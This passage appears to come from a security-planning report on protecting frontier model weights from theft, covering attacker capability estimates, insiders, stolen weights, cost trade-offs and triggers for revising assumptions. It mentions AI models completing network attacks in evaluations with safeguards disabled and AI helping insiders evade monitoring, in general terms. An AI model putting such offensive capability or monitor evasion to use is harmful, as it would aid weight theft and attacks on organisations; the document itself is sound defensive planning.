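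Misused closed models come first because attackers need no special resources to use them and get current frontier capability. The provider may close the attacker's account, but perhaps not before the attack finishes, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the hardened network took only 15.4 hours. AISI switched off the model's safeguards for that test, so this figure applies only to an attacker who gets past them.

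Public evidence can't show how capable states' private models are, or how much states have privately improved open-weight ones. A developer that plans for state attackers should therefore assume they have at least the capability of the best restricted closed models, though this could still be too low.

An insider with legitimate access to the weights can skip most of the stages in the table, including the ones where AI helps most. A better model might help that person hide evidence or copy a file without being detected by a monitoring system, but the main protections against insiders are limits on what any one employee can do alone.

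Theft of the developer's own models would immediately raise the capability of whoever holds them. If the developer's internal models are three months ahead of the public frontier, an attacker who obtains the newest one has an *L* of minus three. In the main case, the year-long redesign would then have to withstand attackers with about nine times today's public frontier horizon. The developer would also have to protect its next model from an attacker using the stolen one, so its plan for responding to stolen weights should include immediately raising the capability it assumes attackers have.

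### The cost of setting the floor too high

For basic measures, overestimating attackers' capability does little harm, since the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* recommends the same measures against traditional threats. A company that patches quickly and removes exposed services is better protected from ordinary criminals, even if no attacker ever uses an open-weight model.

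More demanding measures are harder to justify this way. Isolating the systems that hold weights slows down researchers who need them every day. A new facility takes money and specialists away from other work, perhaps including the insider controls that would have prevented an actual theft. Setting the floor too high could also lead a developer to treat every weakness as urgent, and its staff might then fix a minor internal flaw before a serious external one.

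Suppose a redesign costs $20 million and losing the weights would cost the developer $1 billion. The redesign is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by more than two percentage points. If the developer builds it expecting a five-point reduction and the true reduction is one point, it loses $10 million in expected value. If it expects a one-point reduction, declines to build, and the true figure is five, it gives up $30 million. Underestimating the benefit is the more expensive error in this invented example, though other numbers would reverse that. There are two further reasons to lean towards the higher floor. Stolen weights harm other people, which the developer's own accounts leave out, and a developer can relax a rule in a day but needs *B* months to add a missing defence.

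Sceptics can point out that attacks in the public records haven't become faster. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have kept up with a larger number of more serious flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using these systems at scale, but they can't tell which explanation is right. The Jakarta Post reports AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but doesn't identify the models. If attackers have been slow to adopt the tools, a developer that set a high floor has added protections before needing them, though it may need them later. That is acceptable for cheap measures. For expensive ones, the possibility of slow adoption is a reason to build in stages and check the evidence before each stage.

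### When to revise the floor

Haigh advises treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. An annual review would be too slow at the current pace, since models could pass through two or three doublings between reviews. A fixed review every three months would do better, and some events should prompt a revision straight away:

- An open-weight model solves a hardened network such as Zero Energy. The developer should then assume that attackers can cross well-built networks, and check how much of its own security depends on the layout of its network.
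- Any model, open or closed, completes an attack against an active security team without being noticed. This would fill the empty row in the stage table. If the model is closed, the lag gives a rough date for when open-weight models might follow.
- An open-weight model reliably exploits hardened software without a published fix to work from. Fast patching would then protect less, and compartments and exposure limits would matter more.
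- Investigators confirm that an attacker privately ran a strong open-weight model. The developer should raise its estimate of how many serious attempts to expect, even if the model's capability was already in its plans.
- Someone publishes or leaks a scaffold that greatly improves an existing open-weight model. The floor can then rise without a new model.
- The developer's own internal tests show a jump in hacking ability. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed two networks when an earlier version had not, so the developer should test new versions as well as new models. Security staff should learn of the result immediately, because the time left before attackers have something similar has started to run.
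- Thieves obtain any frontier developer's weights. Other developers should then assume that some attackers have that model, even if nobody has published it.

Developers should also revise their plans in response to good news. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models, the floor would rise more slowly, and a developer could assume a longer lag for projects it hadn't yet started. A single short delay, like Z.ai's with GLM-5.3, doesn't justify assuming a longer lag.
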